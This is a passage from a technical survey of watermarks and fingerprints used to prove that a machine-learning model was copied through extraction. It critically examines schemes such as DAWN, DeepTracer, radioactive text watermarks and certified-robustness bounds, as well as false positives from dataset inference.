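The owner can calculate how many false answers to give. Suppose there are one million customers, and the owner wants the chance that an unrelated model matches any of their trigger sets to be less than $2^{-64}$. Each set must then have a false positive rate below $5.4 \times 10^{-26}$. If a surrogate must return at least half of a set's false labels to match, each set needs 109 false labels with ten classes, or 27 with 256 classes. In a typical attack of 100,000 queries, 109 false answers are about one in 900.

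*DAWN* reports two extraction attacks, each on three source models. All six surrogates returned between 71% and 100% of the false labels, so none escaped detection. Four were more than five percentage points less accurate than their source models, three of them by about 20 to 30 points. Of the two that stayed within five points, one classified traffic signs and returned 100% of the false labels, and the other classified 256 kinds of object and returned 94%.

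A thief can make the surrogate less likely to memorise isolated errors, for example by using dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. In a test with 250 false labels on CIFAR-10, a surrogate trained normally reached 79% accuracy and returned 92% of the false labels. With dropout, it reached 77% accuracy and returned 25%, short of the required half.

Lowering the requirement would catch that surrogate but make screening many customers less reliable. A quarter of 109 labels is about 27. An innocent network that matched each label with probability one tenth would match 27 or more about seven times in a million, so checking it against one million trigger sets would produce about seven false alarms. The real number should be lower, because the labels are deliberately wrong and accurate networks tend to predict the right ones. If the owner already suspects one customer,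 27 matches are still strong evidence.

In an attack that Lukas and colleagues designed for DAWN, the thief submits several versions of each picture, such as crops and mirror images, and averages the answers. If DAWN treats the versions separately and falsifies one answer in 900, ten versions of a picture will rarely get more than one false answer, and the other nine will outweigh it. This was the only attack that removed DAWN's watermark on CIFAR-10, but ordinary extraction was enough on ImageNet.

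*DAWN* proposes hashing the activity in a middle layer of the source model instead of the picture itself, so that similar pictures get the same treatment. In a test on handwritten digits, this worked for over 85% of the falsified pictures when the changes were small, but crops and mirror images are larger changes. The paper also concedes that a thief with unlimited natural data could remove the watermark by fine-tuning the surrogate or extracting a second surrogate from the first.

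### Trigger pictures built from the task itself

*DeepTracer* starts from the same diagnosis as Jia and colleagues but changes the trigger pictures as well as the training. An added square is foreign to the task, so ordinary queries contain nothing like it. *DeepTracer* therefore assembles its triggers entirely from ordinary photographs:

1. Group the classes by how similar their features are, and choose one representative class from each of four groups. On CIFAR-10, these were airplane, cat, horse and truck.
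2. Shrink one photograph from each class and tile the four into a single picture.
3. Label the result with the class that an unmarked model considers least likely, in this case "frog".
4. Train the network on ordinary and tiled pictures, with an extra loss term that draws outputs with the same label together and pushes different classes apart.
5. Extract a practice surrogate, and keep the 2,000 tiled pictures that transfer to it most reliably and do not get the taught label from an unmarked model.

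The triggers are tiled pictures made up of features that a thief has to copy for the surrogate to recognise airplanes, cats, horses and trucks. The owner declares a suspect model stolen if it classifies at least 20% of the triggers as "frog", a threshold chosen after comparing marked and unmarked models.

Many of the extraction results in *DeepTracer* come from poor surrogates. On ImageNet, for example, the surrogates returned more than 99% of the taught labels but classified only about 19% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 57% to 64% for the source models. A more useful test used a CIFAR-10 source model with 85.71% accuracy. The thief queried it with CIFAR-10 photographs and trained surrogates of five designs, all of which stayed within five points of that accuracy:

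| Surrogate's design | Accuracy | Taught labels returned |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the source model | 83.49% | 83.45% |
| AlexNet | 83.26% | 71.45% |
| VGG16 | 82.08% | 58.50% |
| ResNet18 | 81.16% | 51.65% |
| DenseNet161 | 83.30% | 42.30% |

Every surrogate was above the threshold, but a thief who switched to a very different design removed half of the watermark and lost almost no accuracy. The number of queries also matters. In another CIFAR-10 test, the surrogate returned 31.45% of the taught labels after 200,000 queries and more than 90% after a million.

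The watermark came closest to being missed when the thief knew the tiling method and the four classes. The thief built similar pictures, gave them random labels and fine-tuned the surrogate on them, which reduced the share to 27.10%. *DeepTracer* also reports that its watermark survives "transfer learning", but in that test the thief adapted the marked network to a new task. The result is little evidence about Lukas and colleagues' attack, in which the thief starts from an unrelated pretrained network and never has the marked weights.

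### Marks that pass from text to a language model

Language models have an advantage over classifiers here because each answer contains hundreds of small choices that can carry a signal. Sun and colleagues watermarked ordinary answers, and a surrogate trained on them still used the secret sentence patterns on 57 of 100 mathematics problems. A watermark that appears only in response to a secret prompt would not carry over in this way, because customers never type the prompt and the marked response therefore doesn't enter the surrogate's training data.

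A statistical text watermark spreads its signal across many word choices, using a key and the preceding words to determine which of several suitable next words the model favours. A surrogate trained on many such texts learns the same preferences, much as it would learn a writing style. Researchers call this inheritance "radioactivity".

The inherited preference may be slight, so detection depends on how much text the owner can collect from the suspected surrogate. Suppose the key marks half of all words as favoured, and a surrogate picks favoured words 52% of the time. In a text of 512 words, that is about ten extra favoured words, while chance alone typically moves the count by 11. In 10,000 words, it is 200 extra, against a typical chance variation of 50. An unrelated model would produce an excess that large about three times in 100,000. Longer texts make detection easier because the excess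 grows in proportion to length, while chance variation grows only with the square root of length.

*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) measured a much stronger effect. Two watermarked models each continued 40,000 short passages by 512 tokens, and the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the openly released Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each set of texts to make two surrogates. Their test detected the watermark in 79.2% and 81.1% of the texts these surrogates wrote. For control surrogates trained on text from unmarked versions of the same models, it flagged 1.4% and 1.3%. If detections were independent across texts, an owner who collected ten texts and required four detections would miss a surrogate about once in 1,000 times and wrongly flag a model like the controls less than once in 100,000. However, two controls are too few to show how much the false positive rate varies among models that weren't trained on watermarked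 text.

*TextSeal* (2026) also reports that all three text watermarks it tested passed to surrogates, with signals well beyond a 1% significance threshold. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) cites earlier experiments with p-values below $10^{-30}$, which means an unmarked model would have less than that probability of producing so strong a signal. A p-value this small can come from a weak preference measured over a lot of text, so a short sample may not be enough to detect the watermark.

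The test in *TextSeal* also requires unusual access. The owner feeds the surrogate the texts it was trained on and records the surrogate's top prediction for the next word at each position. The test has to allow for favoured words that appear earlier in the same text, because the surrogate might be repeating them. *Watermark Basins* (2026), which proposes a test that needs only the suspect model's answers, calls this access idealised. An owner may have logs of the answers it served, but a competitor's service may not reveal its word-by-word predictions.

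A thief can also weaken the watermark that a surrogate inherits. *DITTO* (2025) cites research from the same year in which paraphrasing the model's answers before training, or counteracting the watermark's preference as the surrogate generates text, largely erased it. Paraphrasing millions of answers would make extraction more expensive, though perhaps not by much if a cheap model does it.

A surrogate can inherit a watermark without being trained on the marked model's text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the surrogate received only the numerical scores that the marked model gave to the surrogate's own attempts. The scores favoured certain answer forms and solution strategies, and the surrogate adopted them. The watermark was still detectable after further training, although an attack aimed at it weakened it more than that training did.

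### Where such a test would matter

Anthropic based its February 2026 allegation on counts of exchanges and fraudulent accounts on its own service. These counts can show that somebody collected answers on a large scale. Whether a particular company then trained a particular model on those answers is a separate question, which an inherited watermark could help answer. The same question arises with OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot in September 2026.

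No text watermark could have supported Anthropic's February claim. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that marking applies to models launched in the European Union from 2 August 2026. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that older models will follow. It gives compliance with the EU's AI Act as the reason and doesn't mention extraction.

If a similar campaign took place now, its size would help the owner detect the watermark in the surrogate, since the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic alleged are 400 times the number of texts in the *WoE Wrote It?* experiment. But the thief might dilute the signal by mixing the exchanges with far more text from elsewhere. Anthropic explains that the watermark acts only where several words would do equally well, so it is sparser in factual passages and generally weaker in code. A surrogate trained mainly on programming answers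 would probably inherit less of it.

DAWN's method of tracing a surrogate to a customer would be hard to apply to the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's allegation, which average about 670 exchanges each. To give each account its own set of 109 false answers, the owner would have to falsify about one answer in six, which no paying customer would tolerate. The owner could instead combine the false answers from all the accounts believed to belong to one campaign. Falsifying one answer in 1,000 would still provide about 16,000 false answers, but the owner would first need other evidence, such as traffic records, to link the accounts.

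Even a clear statistical match would be open to dispute, because a company's model can also inherit the watermark from training on Claude outputs that other people have published online.

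## What can be proved about robustness

An experiment shows only that a watermark survived the attacks that were tried, while a proof can cover every surrogate in a defined set, including surrogates from attacks not yet invented. The proof's value depends on which surrogates are in that set. Most proofs so far cover models whose weights are close to the source model's, but the surrogates that real thieves produce are usually further away.

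### A floor on trigger accuracy

Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, start from an ordinary trigger set. Let $f(\theta)$ be the share of trigger inputs for which a network with weights $\theta$ returns the label it was taught. A small change to the weights could in principle make $f$ collapse, and nobody can check every such change. The owner therefore adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight, measures $f$ on the noisy copy, and repeats this 10,000 times. The ownership test then uses the median of the results instead of $f(\theta)$.

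Write $h_p(\theta)$ for the accuracy at the $p$-th percentile of the noisy copies, so that $h_{50\%}$ is the median. If a thief changes the weights by $\delta$, and the length of $\delta$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below $\varepsilon$, then

$$h_{50\%}(\theta+\delta) \;\ge\; h_{p}(\theta), \qquad p = \Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The owner can estimate the right-hand side before releasing the model.

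The proof compares two distributions of noisy copies, one centred on $\theta$ and the other on $\theta+\delta$. Along the direction of the change, they are bell curves with centres at most $\varepsilon$ apart, and in every other direction they are identical. Suppose a share $p$ of the copies around $\theta$ score below some accuracy $y$. The change raises this share most when all the low-scoring copies lie on the side the distribution moves towards, and even then the share rises to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\varepsilon/\sigma)$. This bound equals one half when $p=\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)$. If $p$ is smaller than that, fewer than half of the copies around $\theta+\delta$ score below $y$, so their median accuracy is at least $y$.

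With $\sigma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, $p$ is 15.9%. For triggers made by printing text over photographs, Bansal and colleagues certified these floors:

| Largest change in the weights | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 95% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 47% |
| 0.8 | 93% | 3% |
| 1.0 | 51% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 5% | 0% |

With a decision threshold of 30%, the owner of the CIFAR-10 model is guaranteed to detect every surrogate within a distance of 1, subject to a small statistical error in estimating the percentile. More noise extends the certificate. Raising $\sigma$ to 1.2 increased the floor at distance 1 from 51% to 98%, while test accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.2%.

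Fine-tuning moves the weights much further. On CIFAR-10, one pass through the thief's data at a low learning rate moved them by 2.85, and ten passes by 8.45. At ten times that learning rate, one pass moved them by 19.93. The researchers estimate that in most settings the weights leave the certified region after 0.03 to 0.3 of a pass.

Fine-tuned models remain accurate at distances well beyond 1.8 from the original, so a certificate reaching 3 or 20 would be very useful if anyone could obtain it. Bansal and colleagues argue that certifying distances beyond 1.8 would be meaningless, because the most damaging change they found of that length cut the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.4%, which is no better than guessing. But they were searching for the worst model at each distance, whereas a thief would look for an accurate one.

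The certificate also covers only false negatives. Its designers assume that reference models rarely return the taught labels. The owner has to add noise to the suspect model's weights, so the guarantee does not apply to a model that can only be queried through a service.

### Triggers on which nearby models agree

Pautov, Bogdanov and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Robust Watermarking of Neural Networks*, leave the source model unchanged and choose the triggers more carefully. They call the method a watermark, but it is strictly a fingerprint because it embeds nothing in the model. They blend two photographs from different classes and keep the blend as a candidate if the source model assigns it to a third class. They then make 64 proxies, which imitate surrogate models, by adding random noise to the source model's weights, up to a distance of 40. A candidate joins the trigger set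 only if all 64 proxies give it the same label as the source model.

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a randomly drawn proxy agrees with the source model on picture $x$. If all $m$ sampled proxies agree, the lower confidence limit they use is

$$\hat p = (\alpha/2)^{1/m}$$

which is about 94% for $m=64$ and $\alpha=0.05$. From this they derive a floor on expected trigger accuracy: a new proxy should return at least a share $\hat p$ of the taught labels on average. This also limits the false negative rate. If proxies miss at most 5.6% of the labels on average, then at most 11% of them can miss half the labels or more, because a larger share would push the average above 5.6%.

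Confidence in this floor is very low. The lemma holds with probability at least $(1-\alpha)^n$ for $n$ triggers, which is 0.6% for $\alpha=0.05$ and 100 triggers. An owner could raise this to about 95% by setting $\alpha$ to 0.0005, which would lower the floor only to 88%.

Selecting pictures by these checks can also make the agreement rate look higher than it is. If proxies agree on each candidate picture with probability 90%, about one candidate in 850 will still pass all 64 checks by luck, and a procedure that keeps drawing candidates until 100 have passed will collect only these lucky ones. Their true agreement rate is 90%, below the supposed minimum of 94%. The owner can avoid this by testing the finished trigger set on new proxies. If none of 64 new proxies fell below the decision threshold, the false negative rate for such proxies would be at most 4.6% at 95% confidence.

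Pautov and colleagues trained surrogates on the source model's answers and found them at distances of about 45 to 55 on CIFAR-10 and 82 on CIFAR-100, all outside the lemma's limit of 40. The surrogates still returned between 74% and 85% of the taught labels, so the triggers work better than the lemma can explain. The distances also count against the paper's suggestion to protect honest developers by treating every model outside the limit as independent and choosing triggers on which such models disagree with the source. Under that rule, all these surrogates would count as honest.

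### Bounds on both error rates

Two later schemes have bounds on both false positives and false negatives. Both protect visual foundation models, which turn a picture into a list of numbers that other developers adapt to their own tasks. *ACTIVEMARK* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2025) assigns a random 32-bit message to each of 1,000 secret pictures. A small network writes the message into the model's internal activity, and another reads it from the output. A picture counts as detected if at most five bits are wrong, and the verdict depends on the number of detected pictures.

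One method bounds the error rates by using fine-tuning, distillation and pruning to sample models derived from the source model and models independent of it. It estimates how often the message bits match in each group and treats the 1,000 pictures as independent trials. The probability that a derived model scores below 750 is then at most one in a million, and the probability that an independent model scores above 600 is at most one in 10,000. A single threshold of 750 would satisfy both bounds.

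However, the formula mistakenly uses the probability that a single bit matches instead of the probability that a picture counts as detected. Suppose fine-tuning leaves each bit correct with probability 80%. The formula then gives an expected score of 800 detected pictures and a probability of less than 1 in 10,000 that the score falls below 750. But a picture with 32 such bits has five or fewer errors, and so counts as detected, only 36% of the time. The real score would therefore be about 360, and the owner would miss the copy. The same mistake is harmless for independent models because it overstates the probability of false positives.

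Treating the pictures as independent is also risky, because one round of fine-tuning can damage all the messages at once. If 99 out of 100 surrogates keep every message and the other loses them all, each picture has a detection rate of 99%. The formula would then give a false negative rate of almost zero, but the true rate is 1%.

The measured results already conflict with the bound. After Chistyakova and Pautov pruned 40% of the weights from a marked model, they detected only 49.5% of the pictures. Under the bound, a derived model should almost never fall below 75%.

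*RandMark* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) reads each message from several randomly disturbed versions of the picture and averages the errors. It uses a different embedding method but repeats the earlier bounds unchanged, and it adds a lemma that works with detected pictures instead of single bits. The lemma subtracts a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$ from the detection rate $\hat p$ measured on $n$ pictures, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. The Chernoff bound, a standard inequality, then limits the probability of a score below the threshold.

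One of their fine-tuned models had a detection rate of 87%. With $n=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.001$, the margin is 5.9 points, and the lemma limits the probability of a score below 750 to about one in 86,000. Another model, fine-tuned from the same kind of source to outline objects in pictures, had a rate of exactly 75%, for which the lemma gives no useful limit. The small probability for the 87% model therefore accounts for variation between pictures but not for a thief's choice of a different kind of fine-tuning.

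That limitation applies to every bound based on sampled models. A thief who knows how the owner drew the sample can look for a modification that the sample did not include, or repeat the sampled modification that weakened the watermark most.

### Noise fitted to each layer

*Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee for every change within a region to image generators, using Stable Diffusion v1.4. The watermark has no secret prompt. The owner keeps a frozen copy of the original generator and uses it as a private classifier to test whether "cat" or "dog" better describes a picture. The owner then trains the released model so that its pictures for an ordinary prompt still look right to people, but the private classifier assigns them to the wrong animal.

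Fine-tuning moves some layers of a generator much more than others, and the pattern was similar across the data sets they tried. They measure it in a short trial run and give each layer $l$ noise $\sigma_l$ in proportion to its movement, with the total amount of noise fixed. The certificate then covers every change $\delta$ for which

$$\sqrt{\sum_l \frac{\lVert\delta^l\rVert^2}{\sigma_l^2}} \;\le\; R$$

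where $\delta^l$ is the part of the change in layer $l$. The region is wider in the directions in which fine-tuning tends to go. $R$ was 1.48 with fitted noise and 0.81 with the same total noise spread evenly. Qi and colleagues also prove that nobody can enlarge the region from these measurements alone, because for any change outside it, some classifier consistent with the measurements would fail the test.

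The region is small in absolute terms. The overall noise level was 0.01, so in a layer with that much noise, $R = 1.48$ permits a total change of about 0.015. The deliberate attacks in the experiments changed the weights by 0.2 to 0.8, which is outside the region unless the change falls mainly on layers with far more noise. The test still detected the watermark 96.5% of the time even after a change of 0.8, at a false positive rate of one in a million. Without noise during the check, detection fell to zero after a change of 0.2.

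For the theorem behind the verdict, let $W$ be the share of the suspect's pictures that the private classifier assigns to the wrong animal, and let $\zeta$ be the highest share that an unmarked generator could produce. With $N$ pictures for each of $M$ noisy copies, the test is positive if

$$\sqrt{MN}\,(W-\zeta) \;>\; t\,\sqrt{W(1-W)+\zeta(1-\zeta)}$$

where $t$ depends on the false positive rate the owner will accept. With 100 pictures, ten noisy copies, $\zeta = 10\%$ and a rate of one in a million, $W$ has to exceed about 18%. An honest generator with a true share of 20% would fail this test about 96% of the time. The small false positive rate thus depends on $\zeta$ being right for every honest generator, and the main experiments used a single reference, the frozen original.

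### Same function, distant weights

Distance between weights is a poor measure of how much two networks differ. If two neurons in the same layer have incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), swapping them and rearranging the next layer to match leaves every output unchanged. But the swap moves the incoming weights alone by a distance of 2, which is more than any certified change in the table for CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

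The certificate is easy to extend to networks whose neurons have been reordered. Bansal and colleagues add the same amount of noise to every weight, so reordering the neurons doesn't change the median trigger accuracy, and the certificate applies equally around every reordered version of the network. In their tests, shuffling the neurons left all the triggers intact.

Rescaling is more troublesome. In many networks a thief can divide a neuron's incoming weights by 100 and multiply its outgoing weights by 100 without changing any answer. If the owner then adds noise of the usual size to the incoming weights, the noise affects the output 100 times as much, and the noisy copies may lose the watermark. The plain trigger test would still work, because the answers are the same. An owner should therefore run both tests. After 32 seconds of retraining the last layer, for example, the noisy test of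 Bansal and colleagues found none of the triggers, while the plain test found all of them.

These certificates do not cover extraction. A surrogate trained from random weights does not start near the source model, and if its architecture is different, the distance between the two models' weights is undefined. When Pautov and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 surrogates on the answers of a model with the certified watermark, the surrogates returned at most 8% of the taught labels.

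### Why no test can catch every surrogate

A thief with enough resources can ignore the source model and train an honest one, which the test must not flag. The same conflict affects thieves who take only a little. Consider surrogates made in some particular way and a population of reference models. Let $d$ be the largest difference that any yes-or-no test could achieve between its rate of positive results on the surrogates and its rate on the reference models. The owner's test achieves a difference of $(1-\text{FNR})-\text{FPR}$, which cannot exceed $d$, so

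$$\text{FNR}+\text{FPR} \;\ge\; 1-d$$

However well the owner designs the watermark, the two error rates must add up to almost 1 when $d$ is close to 0.

In DAWN, which falsifies a small share of a service's answers, $d$ depends on how many answers the thief takes. Suppose one answer in 900 is false, and all the others match the labels the thief would have written by hand. If the thief trains on $n$ answers, the probability that none is false is $(1-1/900)^n$. If none is, the thief has the same training data as an honest developer who labelled the same pictures, and no test can separate their models. The sum of the error rates is therefore at least 0.90 for 90 answers and 0.37 for 900. For 9,000 answers the bound is 0.00005, too small to matter in practice.

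As the number of answers rises from 90 to 9,000, any useful test has to change from mostly negative to mostly positive results, and it will miss some of the surrogates in between. Similar training data narrows the gap further. Pautov and colleagues found that reference models trained on the same photographs as the source model matched more than half of its triggers.

### Unremovability against a limited thief

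Because of this conflict, a theorem that a watermark is unremovable has to assume some limit on the thief. Adi and colleagues allow the thief to know that the model is watermarked and which algorithm embedded the watermark, so that limit cannot be ignorance of the method.

Christ and colleagues restrict what the thief knows about the original model. A language model computes a score for each of the $n$ tokens in its vocabulary, and a constant called a bias can raise or lower each score. Their owner adds an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation $s$ to every bias and keeps these numbers as the key. To check a suspect's weights, the owner subtracts the original biases and tests whether the remainder correlates with the key. The theorem makes two assumptions:

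- After seeing the marked biases, the thief's uncertainty about the original ones follows a Gaussian distribution centred on the marked values, with standard deviation $s$ for each bias.
- Loss of quality is the straight-line distance between the thief's biases and the original ones.

Under these assumptions, a thief who stays within a distance of $sn/\sqrt{\log n}$ of the original has a negligible chance of removing the watermark. Embedding it took a change of only about $s\sqrt n$. The thief needs a larger change because he does not know the direction of the owner's change. A step of length $r$ in an unrelated direction typically undoes only about $r/\sqrt n$ of the owner's change, so undoing all of it takes a step of roughly $sn$. With 50,000 tokens, and ignoring constant factors, removing the watermark takes a change about 60 times as large as embedding it.

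The assumption about the thief's uncertainty can easily fail. If the original model is public, the thief can use it. If the original was designed without biases in its last layer, the thief can set all the biases in that layer to zero and recover the original exactly.

A second theorem covers detection from text alone and needs more assumptions. The thief may change only the last layer's biases, and the changes must roughly preserve the sum that normalizes scores into probabilities. The text must contain enough distinct tokens, and the random numbers attached to them must be independent. At a constant fraction of these tokens, the altered model must have had several plausible choices and kept its probabilities close to the original's. Christ and colleagues argue informally that a thief would gain nothing by changing other weights, and leave the proof to later work.

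Their bound on the false negative rate is $e^{-s^4T}$ for $T$ distinct tokens. With $s=0.3$ and 100 distinct tokens, it guarantees only that the owner misses at most 44% of texts. Most responses in their experiments had fewer than 100 distinct tokens.

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, restrict the thief's computing power instead. They consider tasks with yes-or-no labels and measure resources by the size of a circuit, a fixed arrangement of logical operations. The thief receives the whole source model and has to answer the owner's test queries. A watermark, in their definition, must meet four conditions:

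- The source model's error rate on ordinary inputs is at most $\varepsilon$.
- Some procedure with the owner's resources can answer the test queries with an error rate of at most $2\varepsilon$. This condition stands for an honest developer who trains from scratch.
- Every thief within a smaller resource limit makes errors on more than $2\varepsilon$ of the test queries.
- No such thief can reliably tell the test queries from ordinary inputs.

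Under the second condition, a thief with the owner's resources could run the honest procedure and pass, so the third condition can hold only against thieves with fewer resources. The second condition is also a weak guarantee of integrity, because it covers only developers who follow one suitable procedure.

Their main theorem concerns any task that a circuit of size $S$ can learn to error $\varepsilon$ with high confidence. At least one of these must exist:

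- a watermark by an owner of size $S$ that holds against thieves whose size grows more slowly than $\sqrt S/\log S$;
- an adversarial defence of size proportional to $S$, which either answers misleading queries correctly or detects them, against attackers whose size grows more slowly than $\sqrt S/\log S$;
- a transferable attack, meaning queries that look ordinary but mislead every model that anyone can train with resources $S$.

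Queries of the last kind would make poor triggers, because honest models would fail on them too. Głuch and colleagues use encryption to construct a task with such an attack, but the main theorem does not cover that task because it allows several correct answers to one input. They also show that a watermark and a defence can exist for the same task at different resource limits, so the theorem is not a general proof that watermarking is impossible. The theorem establishes only that one of the options exists, and formally only for some input sizes, so it does not provide a watermark for a given network.

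The resource limit is very strict by practical standards. If training takes $10^{18}$ operations, $\sqrt S$ is $10^9$, even before dividing by the logarithm. A thief who fine-tunes with 1% of the training compute uses $10^{16}$ operations, ten million times as many.

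## False positives on honestly trained models

An honestly trained model matches randomly drawn labels only by chance. But many tests use answers that depend on the task, the training data or the network's design, and an honest developer may have all three in common with the owner.

### When the mark is the correct answer

Frontier Stitching, where the taught answers are the correct ones, has this problem in a simple form. Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017), in *Adversarial Frontier Stitching for Remote Neural Network Watermarking*, start from a picture $x$ with the correct label $y$ and shift every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error $J$:

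$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

Le Merrer and colleagues use a key of 100 altered pictures, half of which fool the source model before embedding. They assume that an unmarked network classifies each picture correctly with probability one half. Under that assumption, keeping the false positive rate below 5% requires a threshold of 59 correct answers.

However, another network may still classify a slightly altered 7 as a 7. The team tried their keys on unmarked networks of three designs, all trained on handwritten digits. Some passed the ownership test with $\varepsilon$ at 0.025 or 0.1, but none did at 0.5, so the team advises owners to use strong alterations.

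That advice works only for networks that strong alterations still fool. Developers who harden their networks usually do so by adversarial training, which adds altered pictures with their correct labels to the training data. Even a small gain in resistance can cause a false positive. Suppose an honest network classifies the 50 harmless pictures correctly and resists each of the other 50 alterations with a fixed probability. It then needs only nine of those 50 to reach the threshold:

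| Chance of resisting an alteration | Average score out of 100 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 | 5.8% |
| 20% | 60 | 69% |
| 30% | 65 | 98% |

Raising the threshold helps only up to a point. At 72 correct answers, roughly the threshold that Lukas and colleagues measured on ImageNet, the test would still have about a 99% chance of flagging a network that resists 60% of alterations. Stolen copies may score lower than the original. When Le Merrer and colleagues trained marked networks further on 1,000 newly altered pictures, the average score fell from 100 to between 63 and 82, depending on the design. The test could not distinguish a stolen copy scoring 63 from an honest network scoring 65.

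Other tests look for a wrong answer to the altered input, and produce false positives when the alteration causes many models to make the same mistake. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* describes a fingerprint of this kind for language models. The owner searches for a string that, when placed before a multiple-choice question, makes the source model switch from its usual answer to an unlikely one. For one of the four source models, the strings with the strongest effect also made more independent models give the same unlikely answer than weaker strings did. The method therefore stops searching as soon as the effect on the source model is strong enough.

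### Models trained on the same data

Pautov and colleagues tested their triggers, which are blends of two photographs, on independent models as well as surrogates. The source model was a ResNet34 trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Some independent models were trained on the same CIFAR-10 photographs, and others on SVHN, a collection of house-number digits.

| Model | Training data | Design | Expected labels returned |
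|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | CIFAR-10 | ResNets of other depths | 53.9% |
| Independent | CIFAR-10 | Four other designs | 53.3% to 58.2% |
| Independent | SVHN | Same as the source model | 14.0% |
| Independent | SVHN | Two other designs | 12.7% and 13.3% |
| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, with the source model's answers | Same as the source model | 73.7% to 85.1% |
| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, with the source model's answers | VGG11 | 80.1% |
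| Surrogate | SVHN, with the source model's answers | Same as the source model | 77.7% |

Training data affected the match rate far more than model design did. Random labels from ten classes would give a match rate of 10%, but here the labels are the source model's predictions for the blends. Networks trained on the same photographs evidently tend to assign a blend to the same third class. A threshold of 28%, which by the chance formula allows one false positive in a million, would flag every CIFAR-10 model at its average score.

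A threshold of 66% does much better. If scores follow a normal distribution with the reported spreads, it would wrongly flag about 2% of the independent VGG networks and miss about 5% of the surrogates trained on the source model's top answers alone. A threshold of about 77% would limit false positives among those VGG networks to one in a million, but it would miss roughly three-quarters of those surrogates.

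The SVHN models are an easy test of integrity. They classify digits, so their ten outputs have no natural connection to animals or vehicles, and nobody would suspect one of being a stolen animal-and-vehicle classifier. A competitor's model trained on its own photographs of animals and vehicles would be a more informative test. It might score anywhere between 14% and 58%.

### Dataset inference

Some tests deliberately use traces of the training data as evidence. *Dataset Inference* (2021) proposes a fingerprint for owners whose training data is private. A network tends to be more certain about examples it has trained on, so the owner checks whether the suspect treats the private examples differently from public ones:

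1. Add noise to each example in a random direction, in growing steps, until the suspect changes its answer. The number of steps estimates how far the example is from the network's decision boundary. Repeat this in several directions.
2. Score the results with a small network that has learned, from the source model, to tell private examples from public ones.
3. Declare the suspect stolen if the private examples score higher on average by more than chance would explain.

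The paper reports more than 99% confidence from as few as 50 private examples. But the independent model in its experiments had trained on the same public examples that helped to train the scoring network. *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a harder test, which Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) repeated and analysed in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*. They split the CIFAR-10 training photographs at random into two halves, gave one to the owner and the other to an honest developer, and used the official test photographs as the public examples. They did the same with CIFAR-100. With ten private examples, the results were:

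| Model | CIFAR-10: difference in score | CIFAR-10: p-value | CIFAR-100: difference in score | CIFAR-100: p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's, first half | 1.62 | $10^{-18}$ | 1.80 | $10^{-30}$ |
| Honest, second half | 1.14 | $10^{-8}$ | 0.32 | $10^{-2}$ |
| Honest, public examples | −0.29 | 0.46 | −0.37 | 0.67 |

The test flagged the honest developer's CIFAR-10 model with very high confidence, although the model had not been trained on the owner's photographs. Testing with more private examples strengthened the false positive. Szyller and colleagues tried enlarging the scoring network and varying its training data more, but the p-values stayed at about $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-11}$.

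The honest model had seen neither the owner's photographs nor the public ones, so something other than training on them must explain the difference. The two sets of pictures, or the way they were prepared, may have differed slightly. Szyller and colleagues instead emphasise that models trained on similar data have similar decision boundaries. They prove that, with probability at least one half, two such networks of the same design keep nearly the same average distance from the boundary, and conclude that false positives are at least that likely. This conclusion is too strong. If a stolen model and an honest one give the same reading, the test must be wrong about one of them, but the threshold determines whether the error is a false positive or a false negative.

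The test might work in this experiment with a different threshold. The standard deviations over five runs were 0.08 for the owner's CIFAR-10 model and 0.12 for the honest one, so a cutoff of about 1.4 would usually separate them. The original test uses a threshold of zero, but the threshold should be the difference that honest models trained on similar data produce, and the owner has to train such models to measure it. Surrogates made by extraction might also score below 1.62, which would leave less room for a cutoff.

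Similar data is a realistic problem for private datasets too. *Conflicting Interactions* gives the example of two companies that buy data from the same vendor, which generates a separate synthetic dataset for each from the same source. When the training data is public, even correctly finding that a model was trained on it is not evidence of theft.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) adapts the method to language models and explicitly requires the suspect text and the unseen comparison text to come from the same distribution. This is hard to arrange. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that blog posts differ enough in topic and wording to cause significant false positives, even when the model had trained on neither set. It proposes using a text generator to write the comparison set in the style of the owner's text.

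That remedy needs a lot of text. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tried it on sets the size of a typical benchmark and got the right verdict in 12 of 32 cases. On these small sets, the remedy replaced false positives with false negatives. It missed nearly every set the models had trained on, because the differences between real and synthetic text hid any trace of training. Those differences largely disappeared when the generator could learn from a nearly complete collection of web text.

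### Why unrelated language models agree

Two language models that each answer 90% of exam questions correctly must agree on at least 80% of them. They have learned the same facts from largely the same public text, so their agreement on ordinary questions is poor evidence of copying. Fingerprint designers therefore look for questions on which a model's answer is arbitrary.

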